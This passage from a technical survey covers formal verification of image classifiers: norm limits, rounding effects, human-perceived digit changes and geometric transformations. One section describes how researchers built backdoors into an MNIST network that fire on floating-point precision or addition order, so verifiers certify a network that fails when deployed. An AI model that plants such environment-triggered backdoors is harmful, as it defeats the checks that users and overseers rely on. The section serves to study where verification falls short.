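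Kim and Luedtke improve on earlier programs in two ways. They solve a single program that includes the choice of rival, instead of a separate program for each of the nine rivals. They also work through the network layer by layer to find nodes that can't switch anywhere in the region, and pairs of nodes that can't take certain values together. Checking a single first-layer node under L1 takes very little computation. The largest weight is 1, so by the dual-norm formula a budget of δ can't change the node's weighted sum of pixels by more than δ.

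The tests used nine MNIST networks, with error rates from 2.3% to 7.5%, and ten images for each, one per digit. For every image, a search with six attempts of up to an hour looked for the largest δ that the program could verify. Three of the networks show the pattern:

| Hidden nodes per layer | Mean δ verified, nine programs | One program | One program, layer checks | Time, one program | Time, layer checks |
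| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 29 s | 7 s |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 7.35 | 296 s | 30 s |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 3.88 | 1,184 s | 68 s |

The times are geometric means over the limits that all the single-program methods were run on, which came to 445 cases across the nine networks. The layer checks cut the mean time from 212 to 25.5 seconds and raised the number of cases solved within an hour from 376 to 431. A verified δ of 7.35 is enough to turn seven black pixels white. The verified limits depend as much on the solver as on the networks, since the true limit may be higher wherever the program ran out of time.

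Kim and Luedtke also tried the other norms on the network in the middle row. With the layer checks, the program verified an average ε of 0.032, or about eight grey levels, and an average L2 radius of 0.312. Without them, the average L2 radius was only 0.051, much less than the L1 results already imply. An L2 ball of radius ρ lies inside the L1 ball of radius 28ρ, because 28 is the square root of 784. If the ten images were the same, L1 proofs up to an average radius of 6.35 guarantee L2 robustness up to an average of about 0.227. Without the layer checks, proving the L2 property through the linear constraints of a larger L1 ball would have worked better than using the quadratic constraint directly.

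### Checking a counterexample

Rounding causes trouble even when checking a real counterexample that a tool has already found. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a slightly larger region can contain a counterexample that the original one doesn't. Two tools could then give opposite answers that are both correct.

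Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the constraints in the benchmark file exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software versions and allow an error of 10⁻⁴ only in the outputs. A counterexample that is valid only with this tolerance still earns full points, but it doesn't count as proof that another tool's "unsatisfiable" result was wrong.

An exact check can reject a counterexample merely because of rounding. Most networks use single precision, a 32-bit number format that can't represent 0.1 exactly. The nearest number it can represent is about 0.1000000015, so a pixel at an upper limit of 0.1 fails if the checker reads the limit more precisely than the pixel. For a box, the tool can avoid this by moving the pixel to the next lower single-precision number.

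An L1 limit is harder to check because it requires summing 784 terms, and each addition can round. In single precision, the total for a candidate that uses the whole budget of 5 can be wrong by up to about 0.0002, and the error depends on the order of the additions. Stored images avoid this problem because their changes are whole numbers of grey levels, which can be added exactly and compared with the limit of 1,275.

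### Real numbers and the deployed network

The order of operations also affects the network itself. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. In double precision, the 64-bit format, both orders give 1. A proof about the real-valued function applies only to exact arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues show that the deployed network can behave entirely differently.

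They built a backdoor into a convolutional MNIST network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The backdoor reacts to the computing environment, not to the image. One version uses the sum above to detect the precision. Another adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if ω comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The unexpected value activates the backdoor, which changes the network's predictions.

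The backdoors worked. With the precision trigger, accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. One of the order triggers could be set off just by changing the number of images processed together. In PyTorch on a GPU, that network classified 0.11% of images correctly one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on the first 100 MNIST test images. A set-up passed if it certified none of the images.

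| Trigger | Set-ups that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 10 |

The precision result is the most serious, because every set-up certified images that the network gets wrong when it runs at the other precision. The hardest order trigger, with 512 ones, did not fire in any of the eight environments tested, so the case against the verifiers is weaker there. Still, it is hard to rule out that another environment would use the dangerous order.

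Computing the verifier's bounds more exactly doesn't help, because they would still describe the real-valued network. The problem can also occur without sabotage, as Szász and colleagues cite work in which reordering the operations alone created misclassified inputs. In a network without a backdoor, however, the differences are normally tiny and matter only when the margin is close to zero.

If the deployed network always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, bound propagation that follows them exactly is sound for that network. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. They don't offer a verifier for environments where the order varies, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

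A cruder safeguard works without finding the worst order. When a computer adds k numbers in single precision, each of the k − 1 additions has a rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. Multiplying that limit by k − 1 gives an error bound that holds for every order. For the detector with 512 ones, the bound is about 1,026, which is more than enough to include the dangerous result of 0. For 784 ordinary terms whose absolute values add up to 10, it is about 0.0005. A verifier could widen its bounds by this amount at every node, but it would then fail to prove some properties that hold.

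Binarized networks on stored images can avoid rounding. Once the first layer is multiplied by 255, their weights, constants and pixels are all whole numbers, so software that evaluates them in integer arithmetic computes exactly the function in the proof.

For other networks, VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption visible. Anyone who declares the pixels as `real` allows the solver to ignore floating-point effects and accepts that the result may be unsound for the network as it runs. Declaring a type such as `float32` instead fixes the precision, but Roy and colleagues note that ONNX has no formal semantics yet, so the declaration alone doesn't determine the order of the additions.

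## When a norm limit misjudges similarity

When a proof shows that a network labels every image in a region as a 1, its usefulness depends on which images the region contains. Ideally, the region would contain every image of a 1 that the network has to handle and no other images. A region defined by an L-infinity or L1 limit can include images that don't show a 1 and leave out some that the network has to handle, even when the linear constraints describe the limit exactly.

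### One grey image in every box

Take an image a of a 1 and an image b of a 7, and let m be their midpoint, with mᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2. Every pixel of m lies between 0 and 1, so m is a valid image. Its distance from a in pixel i is

|mᵢ − aᵢ| = |bᵢ − aᵢ|/2 ≤ 1/2,

and its distance from b is the same. At ε = 0.5, m therefore lies in the box around the 1 and in the box around the 7. A classifier that was robust around both images would have to label m as a 1 and as a 7, so no such classifier exists.

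The uniform grey image, with 0.5 in every pixel, gives a stronger result. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so this one image lies in the box around every image there is. A classifier gives it only one label, so at ε = 0.5 it can be robust only around images of that digit. (If only stored images count, the threshold is 128/255, because a stored pixel can't be exactly halfway between 0 and 255.)

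The midpoint argument also works for other norms. Two balls of radius r share a candidate exactly when their centres are at most 2r apart. For example, if the pixel differences between a 1 and a 7 add up to 60, their L1 balls overlap once δ reaches 30. Under L-infinity, one pixel that is black in one image and white in the other keeps the boxes apart at every ε below 0.5. Most pairs of MNIST digits probably have such a pixel, so the argument doesn't rule out robustness at ε = 0.4, though it doesn't show that 0.4 is a sensible limit either.

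### When people see a different digit

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images inside a norm ball that people read as a different digit. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example if the network keeps the old label. The network's error is that it fails to change its answer, the reverse of an ordinary counterexample.

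Their program took an MNIST test image and searched the dataset for images of other digits. It rotated and shifted these slightly, which doesn't change the digit they show, and used the one nearest to the test image as a guide. For the limit on the number of changed pixels, it grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and copied only some of them. It produced 100 images for each limit. One member of the team also altered 50 test images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

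Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Images | Limit | Read as a new digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | none | 0% |
| Made by the program | number of changed pixels | 55% |
| Made by the program | ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| Made by hand | ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Made by the program | ε = 0.4 | 37% |
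| Made by hand | ε = 0.4 | 88% |

One of the networks they tested came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any change of up to ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, its label matched theirs on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but the box contains images that people read as another digit, and for those it guarantees the wrong answer.

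We can't infer from the handmade images how common such images are, because each was designed to succeed. But one such image is still enough to matter for a proof about every image in the box. The few-pixel result is slightly less reliable than it looks, because the reported counts (55 with a new digit, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement) add up to 107.

The few-pixel images give some idea of what an L1 limit of δ allows, although Tramèr and colleagues didn't show people images made under such a limit. In one of them, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the L1 ball with δ = 20 around that 3 contains a 5. The successful images had 25.9 changed pixels on average, so their total change averaged at most 25.9. Gurobi's example uses a much smaller limit of δ = 5.

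### A 1 that moves by one pixel

The opposite failure, a large distance between similar images, is easy to find. Suppose the stroke of a 1 is 20 rows tall and has the values 0.5, 1 and 0.5 across each row, on a black background. If the digit moves one pixel to the right, four pixels in each row change by 0.5. The digit is plainly still a 1, but the changes add up to an L1 distance of 40.

Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel mixes each pixel with its neighbour, so for shifts of up to one pixel, the changes in pixel values grow in proportion to the distance shifted.

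| Shift | Largest change | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 pixel | 0.0625 | 5 |
| 0.2 pixel | 0.1 | 8 |
| 1 pixel | 0.5 | 40 |
| 2 pixels | 1 | 60 |

A limit of ε = 0.1 therefore covers shifts of at most a fifth of a pixel, and δ = 5 covers shifts of at most an eighth. Raising the limits does not solve the problem, because covering a one-pixel shift requires ε = 0.5, and the box around every image then contains the grey image. Covering a two-pixel shift requires ε = 1, which allows every image.

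### Why verifiers still use norm limits

A norm limit is at least precise, unlike a requirement that the image "still looks like a 1". It takes one number to state, and two teams that use the same number, norm and source image are working on the same problem. Anyone can check whether a counterexample obeys the limit by subtracting the source image and computing the norm of the difference.

A distance that matched human judgement exactly would also solve the classification problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for any distance that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. With such a distance, a classifier could label every image correctly by comparing it with one example of each digit and picking the nearest.

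Suppose the nearest image that people would read as another digit is at distance r from the source. If the limit is smaller than r, any counterexample that still shows a recognisable digit is a real error, however many shifted or rotated digits the region leaves out. Robustness within small limits is therefore necessary for a good classifier, but not sufficient.

Whether a limit is small depends on the images. The CIFAR-10 benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition use limits of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. For larger photographs, they cite a case where a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. The competition's largest limit is about a third of the first figure and half of the second.

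One of their results complicates this defence. They trained MNIST networks to withstand changes up to various limits, then tested them on the images that people had read as new digits. Networks trained for larger limits agreed with people less often, and even those trained for limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped but didn't remove the problem. Robustness at a small ε is still worth proving, but a network with a higher certified ε isn't necessarily a better classifier.

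### Limits on neighbouring pixels

L-infinity and L1 norms don't depend on where the pixels are. If we shuffle the pixels of the source and the candidate in the same way, the L-infinity and L1 distances between them stay the same, although neither picture is recognisable any more. Other linear constraints can take pixel positions into account.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* gives an early example. Ehlers checked that noise could not make a network classify an MNIST 3 as a 4. The verifier, Planet, succeeded when each pixel could change by at most 0.08 but timed out at 0.12. Ehlers then replaced the per-pixel limit with a limit on how much the noise could differ between adjacent pixels, to imitate stains on scanned paper. The pixels near the border stayed fixed.

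Let tᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ be the noise in pixel i. For every pair of adjacent pixels i and j, the limit is

−0.05 ≤ tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ 0.05,

or, in terms of the pixels themselves,

- xᵢ − xⱼ ≤ sᵢ − sⱼ + 0.05
- xⱼ − xᵢ ≤ sⱼ − sᵢ + 0.05

A full 28 × 28 image has 28 × 27 = 756 pairs of horizontal neighbours and the same number of vertical ones, or 1,512 pairs in total. These require 3,024 inequalities but no added unknowns. Diagonal neighbours would add 1,458 pairs. In Ehlers's query, pairs in which both pixels are fixed need no inequalities.

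These inequalities preserve the edges of the stroke. Where a white pixel touches a black one, the two must still differ by at least 0.95, so noise can't erase or move the edge. Noise can grow with distance from the stroke. A white pixel can't get brighter, so a black pixel k steps away from it can brighten by at most 0.05k. The same bound applies k steps from a fixed pixel. Six steps from the nearest white or fixed pixel, the noise can reach 0.3, compared with 0.08 in the first query. But the new region doesn't contain the old box, because the box allows one pixel to brighten by 0.08 while the next one darkens by 0.08.

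The three-pixel classifier shows how such a constraint works in a proof. In terms of the noise, its margin is 1.6 + 3t₁ − t₂ − 2t₃, which we can rewrite as

1.6 + 3(t₁ − t₂) + 2(t₂ − t₃).

If the pixels are in a row, each difference is at least −0.05, so the margin is at least 1.6 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 1.35. The image (0.8, 0.45, 0) has exactly this margin. Unlike those of some classifiers, the weights 3, −1 and −2 add up to zero, so equal noise in all three pixels cancels out and no limit on the individual pixels is necessary.

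Planet proved in 9 minutes 2.4 seconds that no noise of this kind turns the 3 into a 4. Since many pixels can change a lot, Ehlers concluded that a linear noise model can shorten the computation. It was shorter than for the query at 0.12, which timed out, but the query at 0.08 was about five times faster. The experiment covered one image, one small network and one rival digit, so it mainly shows that checking such a property is feasible. A tool that accepts only one interval per pixel can't use these constraints, and minimising a linear function over the region requires solving a linear program instead of evaluating a short formula.

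### Shifts are linear, rotations are not

Some changes to a whole image are linear once the right unknown is available. If a digit moves left by a fraction t of a pixel, then

xᵢ = (1 − t)sᵢ + t·sᵣ,

where r is the pixel to the right of i. The source values are known numbers, so this is a linear equation in xᵢ and t. With 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, 784 such equations describe every leftward shift of up to one pixel exactly. A change of contrast α and brightness β is also linear, because it turns sᵢ into αsᵢ + β.

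The shared unknown t keeps the pixels consistent with one another. If the three-pixel image (0.9, 0.5, 0) moves left by a fraction t of a pixel and black comes in from the right, it becomes (0.9 − 0.4t, 0.5 − 0.5t, 0). The margin is then 1.6 − 0.7t, which is never below 0.9. With a separate interval for each pixel, the lowest margin is 0.4, at (0.5, 0.5, 0). That image combines the first pixel's value after the full shift with the second pixel's value before it, so no single t produces it.

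Rotation has no such exact form. To compute a pixel's value in the rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's position back by the angle φ, using sin φ and cos φ. The result usually falls between four source pixels, and the program averages their values with weights that are products of the horizontal and vertical distances. Scaling divides the position by an unknown factor before the same averaging step. Even shifting an image both horizontally and vertically involves multiplying two unknown fractions.

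A verifier can still enclose the possible values of each pixel between linear bounds. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, compare the available forms. For an MNIST digit and one unknown angle, they are:

| Enclosure | Bounds on pixel i | Inequalities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | one number below, one above | 1,568 |
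| Linear | one line in φ below, one above | 1,570 |
| Piecewise linear, two segments | two lines in φ below, two above | 3,138 |

The last two counts include the limits on φ. In the piecewise form, the pixel has to lie above both lower lines and below both upper lines, so the region is still a polytope. More segments bring the bounds closer to the convex hull of the pixel's curve, but the bounds can't be tighter than the hull because linear constraints can't follow a curve that bends inwards. Lowering every lower line by ε and raising every upper line by ε adds pixel noise, so the bounds cover a rotation followed by a change of up to ε in each pixel.

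### Finding a line below the curve

A line that merely looks right on a graph isn't enough for a proof. Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), give a method, called DeepG, that produces guaranteed lines. Their example is one pixel of an MNIST digit that rotates by 0 to 45 degrees:

1. They compute the pixel's value at five angles. At 0.1 radians it is 0.98, and at 0.7 radians it is 0.44.
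2. An LP finds the line that stays below all five points with the smallest average gap. It is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the two points just mentioned.
3. The curve may dip below this line between the samples. The program bounds how fast the gap can change and splits the range of angles until it knows the largest possible dip closely enough. The calculation gives 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
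4. Lowering the line by 0.1 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the curve at every angle in the range.

They find the upper line in the same way and repeat this for every pixel. On a convolutional MNIST network with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, they proved 7.1% of the correctly classified images robust with intervals and 87.8% with the linear bounds. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 0% and 77%. An attack caused misclassification in none of these images by rotating them and in only 1% by shifting them, so the poor results with intervals came from the enclosure rather than the network.

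### More segments or smaller ranges

Batten and colleagues replaced each line with two segments and sent both versions to VENUS, a complete MILP verifier. They used 50 MNIST images, a 30-minute limit and a single range for each transformation. On a convolutional network, the percentages of images proved robust were:

| Transformation | Linear | Piecewise linear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation by up to 10° | 20% | 48% |
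| Scaling by a factor of up to 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Shearing, setting 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Shift, setting 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

The gain was much smaller on a two-layer network, but the results there show that a reported counterexample may not be a real sheared image. Under shearing, the linear version proved 20% of the 50 images robust and reported counterexamples for the other 80%, while the piecewise version proved 26% robust. For at least three images, therefore, the linear version reported a counterexample although no shearing in the range could change the label. The solver had found a misclassified image inside the linear enclosure that wasn't a sheared digit. VENUS is complete only for the enclosure it receives, so it can report such images as counterexamples.

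The alternative to better bounds is to split the range of angles and verify each part separately, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. Batten and colleagues argue against relying on this, since every part needs its own run of the verifier. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made the runs fast. They noticed that the best line must touch at least one sampled point, because otherwise it could move up. Their program, Super-DeepG, therefore tries a line through each sample and calculates its best slope directly, for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. It then uses bound propagation instead of the MILP solver.

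For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the results were as follows, out of 98 correctly classified images.

| Method | Parts | Images proved robust | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepG, linear | 10 | 86 | 48.4 s |
| Batten and colleagues, linear | 10 | 89 | 37.9 s |
| Batten and colleagues, piecewise | 10 | 91 | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG, linear | 10 | 86 | 1.14 s |
| DeepG, linear | 60 | 98 | 210.7 s |
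| Super-DeepG, linear | 60 | 98 | 0.40 s |

The times come from different machines, and Cohen and colleagues took the piecewise result from the earlier publication because they couldn't run that tool. Even so, sixty parts with plain lines settled every image, while ten parts with two segments left seven undecided. The run in the last row is faster than the same tool's ten-part run partly because it uses far fewer samples. With ten samples, the ten-part run takes 0.13 seconds and still proves 86.

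Splitting works this well because a rotation has only one unknown. With three unknowns, such as rotation, scaling and shearing, splitting each into 60 parts would give 216,000 combinations, and tighter bounds on each combination would matter more. Larger images also remain difficult. On a TinyImageNet network without geometric training, Super-DeepG proved 18 of 100 test images robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees.

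### A moving camera

Turning the camera changes the perspective, which rotation and scaling of a flat picture can't reproduce. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the piecewise linear bounds to this case for flat objects such as road signs. For a camera turning sideways in front of an MNIST digit, the share of images that VENUS proved robust fell quickly with the angle:

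| Largest angle | 1° | 3° | 5° | 10° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proved robust | 76% | 57% | 25% | 0% |

The main tests used angles of up to 5 degrees. VENUS finished every MNIST query, so any image it couldn't prove robust had a misclassified candidate inside the enclosure, though not necessarily one that a camera could produce. On networks for German road signs, the tests proved no image robust for any of six camera movements, and 178 queries timed out. A classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible was provably robust on 16% of test images when the camera moved by 10 centimetres, and on 1% when the camera turned by one degree.

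Durand and colleagues suggest splitting the range of angles, as for ordinary rotations, to tighten the bounds. Rendering each unproved image at many closely spaced angles would be a useful first check that takes little compute. Any misclassified view would be a real failure of the network, while an image with no misclassified views might only need a tighter enclosure.
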